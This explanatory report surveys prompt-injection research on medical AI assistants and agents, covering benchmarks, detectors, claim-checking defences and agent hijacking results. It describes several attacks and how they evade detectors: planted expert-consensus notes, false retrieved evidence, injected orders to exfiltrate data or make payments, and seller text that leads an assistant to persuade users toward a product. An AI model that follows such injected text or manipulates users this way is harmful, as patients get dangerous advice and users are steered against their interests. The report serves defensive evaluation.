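*MPIB*, the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), scores each answer by how badly it could hurt a patient. A success rate alone can count an attack that makes an assistant cite a fake paper the same as one that makes it recommend a toxic dose, so a defence could lower the rate by stopping the trivial attacks while the dangerous ones still got through.

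The scale runs from 0 for a safe answer to 4 for a catastrophic one. A score of 2 means moderate harm, such as an answer that could mislead, and a score of 3 means serious harm. The two measures are:

- ASR₂, the attack success rate: the number of attacks with a score of 2 or more, divided by the number of attacks.
- CHER₃, the clinical harm event rate: the number of attacks with a score of 3 or more, divided by the number of attacks.

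For example, Qwen-2.5-72B was tested on 64 cases with false material in a retrieved document. Its answers scored 2 or more in 34 cases and 3 or more in 5 of those. ASR₂ is therefore 34/64, or 53.1%, and CHER₃ is 5/64, or 7.8%. The other 29 successful attacks caused only moderate harm.

Both measures are cut-offs on the same scale, so CHER₃ cannot exceed ASR₂. Unlike the usual measure of attack success, this one does not measure whether the model did what the attacker wanted. A model could follow an injected instruction to change the format of its answer and still score 0.

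The benchmark has 9,697 cases, most of them harmless or borderline questions for comparison. The other 1,226 are attacks, 644 in the user's message and 582 in retrieved documents. Lee, Jang and Choi tested 13 open models, both general and medical, on a held-out portion with 67 attacks in user messages and 64 in retrieved documents. In July 2026 they added three newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows results for six of the 16 models, tested without added defences.

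| Model | Retrieved text, moderate harm or worse (ASR₂) | Retrieved text, serious harm (CHER₃) | User's message, serious harm (CHER₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 59.4% | 1.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 53.1% | 7.8% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.4% | 37.5% | 86.6% |
| Meditron-70B (medical) | 81.2% | 53.1% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.6% | 0.0% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.7% | 0.0% | 70.1% |

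Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B had the same attack success rate for retrieved text, but Llama's answers were seriously harmful in 24 of the 64 cases, while Qwen's were in one.

For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, no retrieved attack led to serious harm. This is the most encouraging result in these studies for connected records, though with only 64 cases the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The moderate-harm figure for GPT-5.5 is hard to interpret because the judge classed 81% of the model's answers to these cases as refusals and 41% as moderately harmful or worse, so it must have classed at least 14 of the 64 as both.

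The table can't establish that retrieved text is much less dangerous than text in the user's message, because the two sets of attacks differ in more than their channel. Nearly all the user-side cases are emergencies, where bad advice is likely to be serious, while nearly all the retrieved cases concern guidelines and research evidence. The user-side attacks mostly pressure or order the model, and the retrieved ones mostly misstate the evidence. A fair comparison would put the same text about the same patient in both channels.

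The absolute rates also depend heavily on the judge, which was a language model. Its verdict was not in a readable form for about 27% of the attack answers, and those answers were all counted as worst-case harm in the main results. This inflates some figures. Meditron-7B's serious-harm rate for user-side attacks was 98.5% under that rule and 10.4% in a check that did not apply it. In the same check, the retrieved-text figures for the two Qwen models in the table did not change, and Llama's serious-harm rate fell only to 34.4%.

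Changing the judge had an even larger effect. Two smaller judge models found no serious harm in Qwen-2.5-72B's answers to user-side attacks, while the main judge had found it in about 60% of the answers with a readable verdict. The main judge's verdicts deserve more weight because the researchers chose it for its best overall performance against human expert labels. Two physicians scored 300 answers and agreed with each other on serious harm 97% of the time, which shows that the category makes sense to doctors but does not validate the judge's figures. The retrieved cases still had a larger share of purely moderate harm when the researchers varied the judge's instructions and the treatment of unreadable verdicts.

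### The defences in MPIB

Lee, Jang and Choi also tried four simple defences on the original 13 models. The first strengthened the developer's instructions by telling the model to rank them above retrieved text. The second used a small model to rewrite the user's message without the suspicious parts. The third cleaned the retrieved documents in a similar way, and the fourth combined the second and third.

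Rewriting the user's message gave the lowest or joint lowest serious-harm rate against user-side attacks for 10 of the 13 models. The lowest rate any model reached with any defence was still 50.7%. For Llama-3.1-8B, rewriting sometimes turned a safe answer into a harmful one, because it removed the patient's details and left only the injected text.

The defences' effects against retrieved text varied by model, so a developer could predict little about how a defence would perform from its results on another model. Stronger instructions reduced Qwen-2.5-72B's rate of serious harm from 7.8% to 1.6%, or from five cases to one. The combined defence reduced Meditron-70B's rate from 53.1% to 37.5%, but raised its refusals of harmless questions from 16% to 34%. Cleaning the documents increased serious harm from 64.1% to 75.0% in MMed-Llama-3-8B, a medical model.

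### From a test prompt to a patient's record

For a real patient to be harmed, someone has to get the text into the record, the assistant has to read it, the answer has to change, and the patient has to act on the answer. These experiments measure whether the answer changes and assume the first two steps. The MPIB researchers did run a small test of the second step. When they mixed one false document with nine others, three ordinary search systems reliably ranked it in the top three, but a patient's record may hold hundreds of documents.

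In most of these tests, the researchers also knew the question when they prepared the text. A stranger who alters a clinic letter does not know whether the patient will ask about exercise, a new prescription or the bill. MedMisBench also dropped questions for which no plausible false sentence would work, keeping 10,932 of 25,726, so its success rates apply to questions that suit the attack. On the other hand, the attacks generally used fixed templates or a fixed set of sentences, while a determined attacker could keep adjusting the text until it worked.

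Exam questions are easy to score because they have one right answer. People ask their assistants vaguer questions, such as "how am I doing?", and a slightly too reassuring reply would be harder to score and perhaps harder for the user to catch. The patients in the JAMA Network Open study followed a script, and none of the studies tracked whether real patients took the bad advice, checked it with a pharmacist or ignored it.

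There is little evidence on current models. The newest commercial model in any of these experiments is GPT-5.5, which the MPIB team queried in July 2026, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since. GPT-5.5 is also the only commercial model from 2026 that was tested with false medical text in retrieved documents. The tests of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only placed the false text beside an exam question.

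Nearly all the models also worked without tools, so they could not look anything up or send anything out. The exception was a small MedMisBench trial with web search on 93 very hard questions. Search cut the attack success rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 81.5% to 16.1%, but a smaller Gemini model still failed on 40.7% of the questions it had first answered correctly. The stronger model could evidently use outside sources to reject false claims about medicine in general. Web search helps much less with a false claim about one patient, such as one about what the cardiologist said at the last visit.

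## Experiments on defences that screen or check the text

Developers can try to catch injected text before it changes an answer. They can warn the model in its prompt, screen the record with a detector, use a model trained to ignore instructions in data, or check the record's medical claims against the patient's findings. Sakib and colleagues, whose paper is the source of the newborn HIV case, compared these four approaches in October 2026.

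The researchers tested two systems in which several AI agents discuss a medical case. MDAgents rates how complex a case is and gives it to one agent or a team. In MedAgents, specialist agents discuss the case until they agree. The researchers ran both systems on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and tested each model alone for comparison.

The main test used 591 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions. For each question, the researchers picked a wrong answer at random and added a passage promoting it to the end of the patient's description. Of the eight types of passage, two gave the model orders and six tried to persuade it, for example by citing an invented study or the supposed consensus of a specialist team. The attack success rate here is the share of initially correct answers that changed to the attacker's choice.

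Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 22% to 61% of cases, depending on the system. Discussion among agents didn't reliably help. With Llama, attacks succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9%) than against a single model (52.2%). Every agent reads the same altered record, so the agents that should outvote a mistake tend to make it too. The table shows the results for MDAgents.

| Defence | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: accuracy without attack | Llama: attack success | Llama: accuracy without attack |
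|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 89.3% | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 90.5% | 61.1% | 78.8% |
| Task repeated after the record | 25.7% | 90.5% | 55.5% | 78.2% |
| Delimiters around the record | 27.8% | 90.5% | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (detector) | 18.7% | 89.3% | 36.3% | 81.4% |
| DataSentinel (detector) | 18.3% | 89.3% | 37.0% | 81.4% |
| PromptArmor (detector that removes text) | 15.0% | 90.7% | 23.9% | 80.4% |
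| Meta-SecAlign (trained model) | not tested | not tested | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| Checking claims against findings | 3.7% | 89.0% | 7.4% | 81.2% |

### Warnings and delimiters

Prompt-based defences add almost no overhead and leave the record unchanged. A developer can warn the model that the record may contain text meant to change its instructions, put markers around the record to label it as data, or restate the task after the record.

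The warning helped Qwen, most of all in MedAgents, where it cut attack success from 21.7% to 11.4%. It did not help Llama in MDAgents, where the model still followed the two passages that gave instructions at least 97% of the time. Delimiters slightly raised the overall success rate in MDAgents with both models. They label the text as data, which gives the model no reason to doubt a false opinion. With Qwen, the false expert-consensus note succeeded in 46% of cases, up from 38%.

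These results are consistent with the MPIB tests by Lee and colleagues, in which simple defences had mixed effects, and with MedMisBench, in which warnings did. Sakib and colleagues tried two of MPIB's defences, a stronger system prompt and a cleaning step for retrieved documents. Neither changed the share of harmful answers by more than 5 percentage points, and in some configurations the share rose.

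Adaptive attacks succeed much more often than fixed ones against prompts of this kind. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a fixed list of attacks had success rates as low as 1% against delimiters and repeated prompts in simulated office and banking tasks, while adaptive attacks had rates above 95%. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly warns that researchers had mostly designed and tested delimiters against fixed, hand-written attacks. A low attack success rate on a fixed list is therefore weak evidence that a prompt-based defence works.

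### Detectors find orders better than false opinions

A detector checks the record before the assistant reads it. Prompt Guard 2, from Meta, is a small classifier that scores how much a text looks like an injection, and DataSentinel is a language model trained for the same task. In this experiment, the assistant gave no answer if either detector flagged the record. PromptArmor uses a general-purpose language model to find injected passages and then deletes them, so the assistant can still answer.

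Prompt Guard 2 completely stopped both types of instructing passage in every system, but it did not change the success rates of any of the six persuading types. PromptArmor did better, but it was also less effective against persuading passages. In MDAgents with Llama, it cut the average success rate from 98% to 2% for instructing passages, but only from 48% to 31% for persuading ones.

The expert-consensus note got past every defence fairly often. Even against the best existing defence for each model, it succeeded in 31% of cases on Qwen (with the warning prompt) and 44% on Llama (with PromptArmor). The note contains no instruction for a detector to find, and specialist teams do write notes like it. The researchers also tried PromptArmor on the false texts from MedMisBench and MPIB, and it flagged none of them.

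A detector can sometimes catch persuasive text. PromptArmor cut the success rate of one type, an opinion from a self-described specialist, from 36% to 1% with Llama. But a developer can't count on an attacker choosing a type that the detector recognises.

Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, used synthetic patients to test a prompt injection detector inside a working application that writes medical reports. The detector compared the text of each request with 55 known injection phrases, measured how unusual the text was and looked for suspicious keywords. It rejected only two of 20 attack scenarios that used the free-text fields of a hospital record. The detector was part of a security redesign that stopped many other attacks. Attacks that tried to change the reported Covid-19 diagnosis through those fields succeeded in 23 of 30 trials before the redesign and 22 of 30 after it. Kearns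 concludes that something other than the language model has to verify clinical outputs.

### Ordinary notes are full of orders

Making a detector stricter is harder in medicine than elsewhere, because clinicians routinely write instructions. For *CLIP*, Mullenbach, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2021) had doctors mark every sentence in 718 hospital discharge notes that told the reader to do something, such as repeat a blood test or pause a medicine. The doctors marked 12,079 of 107,494 sentences, or about 17 per note. The researchers also compared 100 sentences from summaries of these notes with 100 from summaries of news articles, and found that 41 of the clinical sentences were commands or addressed the reader directly, compared with 3 of the news sentences.

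All of those orders were legitimate, so a detector would have to let them through. Outside medicine, *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that its full set of defences flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, mostly ones with instruction-like language, such as technical documentation.

Prompt Guard 2 and DataSentinel did not lower accuracy on unaltered records in the MedQA experiment, which seems to contradict this. But exam questions mostly describe symptoms and test results and leave out the treatment plan, which the student has to supply. They therefore contain few of the sentences most likely to cause a false alarm in a real discharge note.

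False-alarm rates also vary widely between detectors. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran 15 detectors on harmless tool outputs from simulated assistants, such as calendar entries and customer orders. At their default settings, the detectors flagged between 0% and more than 90% of these outputs. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password update. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails but 30.1% of tool outputs in one set of tasks and 66.9% in another, so its low false-alarm rate on prose was a poor predictor of how it would behave in an assistant.

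Public test scores were also a poor guide to detection. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, then counted the injections it caught. PIGuard caught 95.1% on a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but 2.1% on the simulated office, travel and banking tasks. Its training data included 1,116 examples from the first benchmark, so it had seen that kind of document before, though not the attacks used in the test. The best detector on both sets of assistant tasks was trained on injections planted in documents and tool outputs. It caught 82.2% of the attacks in one set and 100% in the other.

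Prompt Guard 2 had almost no false alarms on either set of assistant tasks and caught 69.4% and 57.9% of the attacks at the 1% setting. The attacks were all fixed, so these detection rates are upper limits against a determined attacker. None of the test material was clinical, so the developer of a health assistant would need to repeat the tests on discharge letters and visit notes.

### One injected document among 10,000

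Injected documents are presumably rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. In a hypothetical case, an assistant reads 10,000 documents, one of which contains an injection. Its detector catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, or about 100 of them.

The detector will flag about 100 of the 9,999 harmless documents and has a 90% chance of flagging the injected one. A flagged document therefore has a slightly under 1% chance of being the injected one (0.9 / (0.9 + 100)). Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change that chance. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about one false alarm for each correct flag.

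*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that a detector can separate harmful from harmless text well on average and still block too many legitimate inputs to be worth deploying. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of injection detectors, cites the argument that a very low false-alarm rate is a primary requirement for any detector in real use.

False alarms also accumulate within a single answer. If a summary draws on 20 documents and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In Liu's tests, ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of harmless outputs in the office, travel and banking tasks, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks.

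At the 1% false-positive rate, an assistant that dropped flagged documents without telling the user would leave a harmless letter out of nearly one in five summaries. If it asked the user about flagged documents instead, users would see about a hundred false warnings for every true one and would soon learn to click through them.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A detector can also look for signs of manipulation inside the model. Hauke and colleagues tried this on the discharge letters in which they had hidden instructions to omit illnesses or recommend a drug. They used a second model to translate Gemma's internal activity into ordinary sentences. A judge model then read either those sentences or Gemma's answer, without seeing the letter.

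For the omission attack, the judge flagged 49 of 50 letters with one way of presenting the instruction and 45 of 50 with the other, compared with two and one when it saw only the answers. That is a large improvement in detecting the attack that readers have most trouble noticing, and it carried over to Llama-3.3-70B.

The judge did less well on the drug recommendation, catching 39 of 50 cases with the first presentation but only 7 of 50 with the second, which had made Gemma recommend the drug for every letter. With Llama, it flagged the second presentation as often as it flagged unaltered letters (6 of 50 in both cases).

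The judge wrongly flagged one of Gemma's 50 unaltered letters in each of the two tests. A 2% rate would mean about 200 false alarms in 10,000 documents, though 50 letters are too few to establish whether the true rate is much lower. A health app that rents a commercial model usually can't read the model's internal activity, as a company running its own model can.

### Training a model to ignore orders in data

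Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama that its developers trained to follow only the trusted part of its input. It gave little protection in medical cases. In MDAgents, attack success fell from 60.9% to 54.7%, while accuracy on unaltered records fell by almost 20 percentage points.

The training lowered the success rates of the two instructing passages from nearly 100% to 69% and 79%. But the success rate rose for four of the six persuading types, which contain no orders that the model could ignore. Meta-SecAlign is only one research model, and the large laboratories train their own models against injection with far more resources, so these figures are a poor guide to commercial assistants.

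### Checking claims against the patient's findings

Sakib and colleagues found that models could often recognise unsupported claims that they had followed when answering a question. When a system had followed an injected passage, the researchers separately asked the same model whether the patient's findings supported the passage. The model rejected it 84% to 89% of the time.

They built a defence around that separate check. It runs after the system has given its first answer and needs no training:

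1. **Label.** A small model labels each sentence of the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or as a judgment, such as a diagnosis, recommendation or instruction.
2. **Screen.** A larger model looks for any judgment that supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If there is none, the answer stands.
3. **Check.** The larger model compares every judgment with the findings and with its own medical knowledge. It does not see the system's answer at this point.
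4. **Decide again.** The software deletes the judgments that failed, and the system answers once more from the rest of the record. If every judgment passed, the first answer stands.

In the newborn HIV case, the system had recommended reassurance after reading the false consensus note. The screening model found that the note supported this answer. The checking model accepted a true statement that a detectable viral load put the newborn at high risk, and rejected the note. Without the note, the system again recommended preventive medication.

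On MedQA, the defence cut attack success to between 3.7% and 7.4%, depending on the system, and reduced accuracy on unaltered records by no more than 0.4 percentage points. With the defence in place, the consensus note succeeded in only about 5% of cases in MDAgents with Qwen and 6% with Llama. On MedMisBench, attack success fell from between 16% and 43% to about 5% or less. MPIB was harder to defend because it asks for free-text advice, and the share of harmful answers from MDAgents with Qwen fell from 26.5% to 14.1%.

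The labelling step stops the injected text from serving as evidence for itself. Without it, the consensus note succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases in a smaller test, compared with 10% against the full defence.

Checking claims worked less well against text that gives instructions. With Llama, the two instructing passages still succeeded in 14% and 15% of MDAgents cases, whereas Prompt Guard 2 had stopped them all. A developer could run a detector for instructions first, then check the claims in whatever passes. This would probably work better than either defence alone, but it would also introduce the detector's false alarms.

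The researchers then used 100 questions and Qwen to test attackers who put in more effort. Three attacks, each designed to defeat one step of the defence, succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases, compared with 19% to 52% without the defence. In another test, an attacking model could rewrite its passage up to five times after seeing the system's answer. It succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence.

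An attacker who can keep trying still succeeds about one time in three. The attacking model had no information about the defence, and one told how it worked would probably do better. However, someone who alters a clinic letter would not normally see the answers the patient gets.

The checks use about 8,000 tokens per record, which Sakib and colleagues price at roughly $2 per 1,000 records. But those records are exam questions, and the labelling model makes a separate call for every sentence. The discharge notes in CLIP average about 150 sentences, and a connected record can contain many such notes, so a real deployment would cost considerably more per patient.

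### When the check removes true advice

Across all the systems and benchmarks, the labelling model treated the injected passage as a judgment in 97% of the cases where a system had followed it. The screening step passed on 96% of those records, and the checking model then rejected the passage in 87%. Most missed attacks therefore occurred because the checking model accepted a false claim.

The defence can also reject a true note. The researchers tested this by adding a note in the same style that pointed to the correct answer. In MDAgents with Qwen, accuracy on MedQA was 89% without the note, 98% with it, and 93% with both the note and the defence. On the hardest part of MedMisBench, the true notes raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence lowered it to 52%.

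The losses were concentrated in questions the checking model could not answer by itself, because it keeps a judgment only if it can confirm it. A specialist's opinion is most useful for those same questions. In the running example, the cardiologist may have advised against hard training because of a scan that never reached the connected record. The checking model would find nothing to support the advice and might delete it. Even without an attack, the user would then get the same dangerous summary that an attacker could have wanted.

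Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026), in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, found the same trade-off with retrieved medical evidence. On questions with a misleading passage, a model that ignored the passage was right 86.4% of the time, and one that used it was right 54.7% of the time. On research questions with genuine evidence, ignoring the evidence gave 48.1% accuracy and using it gave 69.7%. Astute RAG, an existing method for reconciling a model's knowledge with outside text, was right 91.1% of the time with the misleading passages but only 54.8% with the genuine evidence.

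Their solution, Med-TrustRouter, chooses a strategy for each question. It collects answers from five strategies, which include answering directly, using the evidence and asking a second model to verify the answer. It then scores each strategy:

score = estimated gain over the direct answer − 0.25 × uncertainty of the estimate

Suppose the system estimates a 70% chance that the direct answer is right and an 80% chance that the answer based on the evidence is right, with an uncertainty of 8 points. The gain is 10 points and the score is 8. If no other strategy is clearly better, the system keeps the direct answer. The only exception is when a separate judge model marks the evidence as trustworthy, in which case the system goes straight to a strategy that uses it.

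The method scored 88.1% on the misleading passages and 70.5% on the genuine evidence, close to or above the better fixed choice in each case. It still overturned 4.0% to 12.9% of initially correct answers across four sets of misleading material. The judge model was about 93% accurate at telling genuine from misleading evidence, and the exception makes its mistakes matter more. Each question took about 5.8 model calls, and the developers needed questions with known answers to train the system.

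The fallback is also less useful for personal records than for exam questions, because a model that ignores the letter cannot report what the cardiologist recommended.

Neither method covers false findings. Sakib and colleagues take the symptoms and test results in a record as given, so a changed laboratory value would be used as evidence to check everything else. They say such changes have to be caught at the source of the data. A laboratory's digital signature could help there.

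## Tests of assistants that can use tools

A false lab value or a planted opinion harms users through the answer they read. An assistant that can use tools can also act on injected text, for example by sending a message or deleting a file. Researchers can score actions more easily than advice because the software logs every tool call, but scores still vary widely between benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 followed the attacker's instructions in 0.4% of attempts on one benchmark and in 10% of cases on another.

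### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents by planting text in material the agents will read. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that entrants in one competition hijacked all 13 models, with more than 8,000 successful attacks.

The company built a benchmark from such attacks with several model developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. It kept attacks that tended to work on more than one model. In each scenario, an agent comes across the planted text while working on a realistic task that involves coding, using tools or operating a computer through its screen. The attacker wants the agent to send out private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make a payment.

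Anthropic publishes its results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, covers 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, covers 1,804 attacks in 37. The table shows an attacker's chance of succeeding in one attempt and at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | July, one attempt | July, within 15 | September, one attempt | September, within 15 |
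|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | – |

Scores on this kind of test depend on the attack list as much as on the model. Opus 5's 15-attempt rate more than doubled between July and September. The model was the same, but Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks to the test. Gray Swan had also begun running the Claude models with their standard misuse safeguards on, which hand some requests to an older model. Claude Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% in July, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, to 6.5% in September.

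The lead over other companies' models is large enough to remain after such changes. In September, most of the non-Claude models had 15-attempt rates between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special injection safeguards, while the other models may have had some, so safeguards don't bias the comparison in Anthropic's favor. But Anthropic helped build the benchmark. The benchmark also leaves out models that competitors had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse.

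Fable 5.1's failures also varied by type of task. Its 15-attempt rate was 4.1% when it worked on a computer screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. A health assistant that fetches records through tool calls is closest to the tool-use case, while one that clicks through a patient portal is closer to the computer-screen case.

### Failures cluster in a few scenarios

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be:

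1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

For Opus 5 in July, p was 0.2%, so the formula gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%. The reported figure was 2.0%. Rounding explains most of the gap but not all of it, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The gap is larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. At 3.1% per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, but the reported figure was 20.0%.

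The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much riskier than others. If one of the 28 scenarios failed on 5.6% of attempts and the other 27 never failed, however many attempts were made, the average failure rate would be 0.2% for one attempt and 2.1% for 15, very close to what Anthropic reported.

The same calculation can mislead when successes are very rare, because rounding can change the result. Fable 5.1's 0.1% is rounded from five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. At 0.07%, fifteen independent attempts would succeed at least once 1.0% of the time, which matches the reported figure. Starting from the rounded 0.1% gives 1.5%, which would wrongly suggest that the successes were clustered.

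Other tests show the pattern more strongly. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 worked 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer screen without safeguards, and that the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached that level by the eighth. Anthropic's July test of web browsing made ten attempts to attack Opus 5 in each of 129 environments, and 3.7% of attempts succeeded. If the risk had been the same everywhere, about 40 environments would have had at least one success, but only 11 did.

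For someone with connected health records, the average is therefore a poor estimate of personal risk. If 10,000 people's assistants read the same injected passage, perhaps in a product description or a clinic's standard letter, about 20 would follow it at the average rate of 0.2%. But all 10,000 would be doing a similar task. If that task resembled the one weak scenario in the example above, about 560 would follow the passage, and if it resembled one of the other 27, close to none would.

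### The model that answers may not be the one on the label

The web-browsing test in the September card used 110 environments and attacks that had first worked on the older Claude Opus 4.7. Without extra safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts (2.6%) on Fable 5.1 succeeded. In 20 of those 29, a cybersecurity safeguard had already passed the session to Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in only 11% of all attempts.

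Roughly 17% of attempts succeeded when Opus 4.8 took over, compared with 1% when Fable 5.1 handled the whole session. The two groups of attempts may have involved different attacks, so Opus 4.8, the older model, isn't necessarily 17 times as vulnerable. Still, a company comparing models for a health app should find out which model takes over when a safeguard is triggered. Fable 5.1 also has a biology safeguard, which passed 5% of sessions to Opus 5.

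Claude Sonnet 5 had an attack success rate of 0.28%, far below those of Opus 5 (2.1%) and Fable 5.1, so greater capability did not bring greater robustness in this test. No attack succeeded against any of the three models when additional software checked incoming data and outgoing actions.

The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 came from the same kind of result in July, and its article pointed out that the zero depended on those extra checks. The zero also depended on the attacks, which had been written for an earlier model and weren't adjusted to get past the checks.

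### Higher rates on office work

*FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark from PromptArmor, tests several newer models. PromptArmor is a security company that shares its name with the detector in the previous section. The benchmark adds attacks to realistic professional tasks from a collection called GDPval. The attacks are modelled on ones the company's researchers have found in real products. One task is to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and manipulating systems.

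| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The average across the original 21 models was 34.9%. The margins of error are wide enough that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 could easily be in the reverse order, but the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 is probably real. Fable 5.2, released in November, did no better than Opus 5, released in July.

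Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also appear in the Gray Swan results. Opus 5's rate here is 25 times its September single-attempt rate, and GPT-5.6 Sol's is about 11 times its July rate. PromptArmor has a reason to prefer high rates, since it sells protection against these attacks and advertises the benchmark's high success rates, and Anthropic has a reason to prefer low ones. But newer attacks and longer tasks could produce gaps this large without bias on either side. Opus 5 is much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol on both benchmarks, and that shared result is better evidence than either absolute figure.

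INFUSE, a benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, tests agents that run commands in a terminal. It has 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios. The researchers tested 19 models, the newest from early 2026. The average attack success rate was 19.6%, with a range from 3.2% to 41.9%.

Models that took more steps to finish a task tended to be easier to attack (a correlation of about 0.5), but within a single model, longer tasks were no riskier than short ones. This is mildly reassuring for medical work, where an agent may need dozens of tool calls to handle one referral. Task length may matter less than whatever makes some models take more steps.

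Nguyen and colleagues also found that stronger instructions in the prompt cut attack success from 58.2% to 14.3% on a subset of particularly successful attacks. Warnings did much less in the medical experiments. The attacks in INFUSE tell the agent to do something unrelated to its task, such as uploading a password file, and a one-sentence warning can be enough for a model to recognize that as suspicious. A made-up specialist opinion is harder to recognize because it is relevant to the task.

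### Health agents and sellers

Few tests of assistants that can use tools have involved health. An early one, *Emerging Cyber Attack Risks of Medical AI Agents* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, April 2025), looked at medical agents that browse the web. Text planted on web pages could make the agents give false information, recommend particular health products, reveal the user's earlier conversations or pass on a malicious link. The attacks worked on agents built with most mainstream models of the time. Those models are several generations old, so the study is useful mainly for its list of outcomes, which covers both advice and actions.

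Product recommendations deserve more attention than the large benchmarks give them. Wellness apps often sell products, and they are also legitimate sources for an assistant to read. In the October 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, the seller could only insert instructions for the assistant into its own product information. It could not change product facts or give the assistant new permissions.

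The researchers built 144 decisions, each with three products to choose from. The seller's product always met the user's basic requirements. It was better than its rivals in a third of the decisions, comparable in another third, and worse on quality and cost in the rest. GPT-5 acted as the assistant, and six language models took turns as the user. The researchers measured whether the user explicitly chose the seller's product, which is stricter than measuring whether the assistant recommended it.

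The directions raised that share by an average of 77.4 points in the most affected software environment, and by 47.0 and 33.7 points in the other two. The assistant did most of the persuading by itself. It looked up the user's needs and past experience, as it was supposed to, and then used them to argue for the seller's product. When the researchers replayed conversations with parts changed, a correct match between the product and the user's circumstances mattered more than extra detail about the offer. In longer conversations, the assistant often adapted its case to the user's objections, and the seller's goal could shape the discussion even when the user declined in the end.

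In a hypothetical health version, an assistant reads a supplement maker's product page and the user's blood tests, which the maker never sees. The assistant finds a low iron result and bases its recommendation on that. The user gets a personal and factually correct argument for a product that may be worse than an alternative.

In this example, the assistant leaks no private data and makes no forbidden tool call, so a benchmark that checks for stolen data, destroyed files and unwanted payments would count the attack as a failure. The commercial motive for such an attack already exists, and the seller needs only the access that an ordinary product listing provides.

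### GPT-Red and training against attacks

Developers make models more robust by attacking them during training. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI was using on its browser agent by the end of 2025. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published in July, describes a much larger version.

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a reward if it works and becomes more likely to do it again:

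1. OpenAI sets up a scenario, such as an agent that reads email, and specifies which text GPT-Red controls and what counts as a successful attack.
2. GPT-Red writes an injection, and a defending model works on its task with the injected text in front of it.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one if it resists and still completes the task.
4. Both models learn from the result, so the attacker has to find new attacks as the defenders improve.

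Without the second condition in the defender's reward, a model could resist every attack by refusing to do anything. OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to produce attacks for training GPT-5.6, and reports that the training did not reduce GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities. It keeps GPT-Red in-house.

OpenAI made its own copy of scenarios from a Gray Swan competition and used them to compare human attackers with GPT-Red, a model trained to find attacks. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans found one in 13%. The Gray Swan benchmark uses attacks from human competitors, so a model can do well on it and still be vulnerable to attacks that a trained machine would find.

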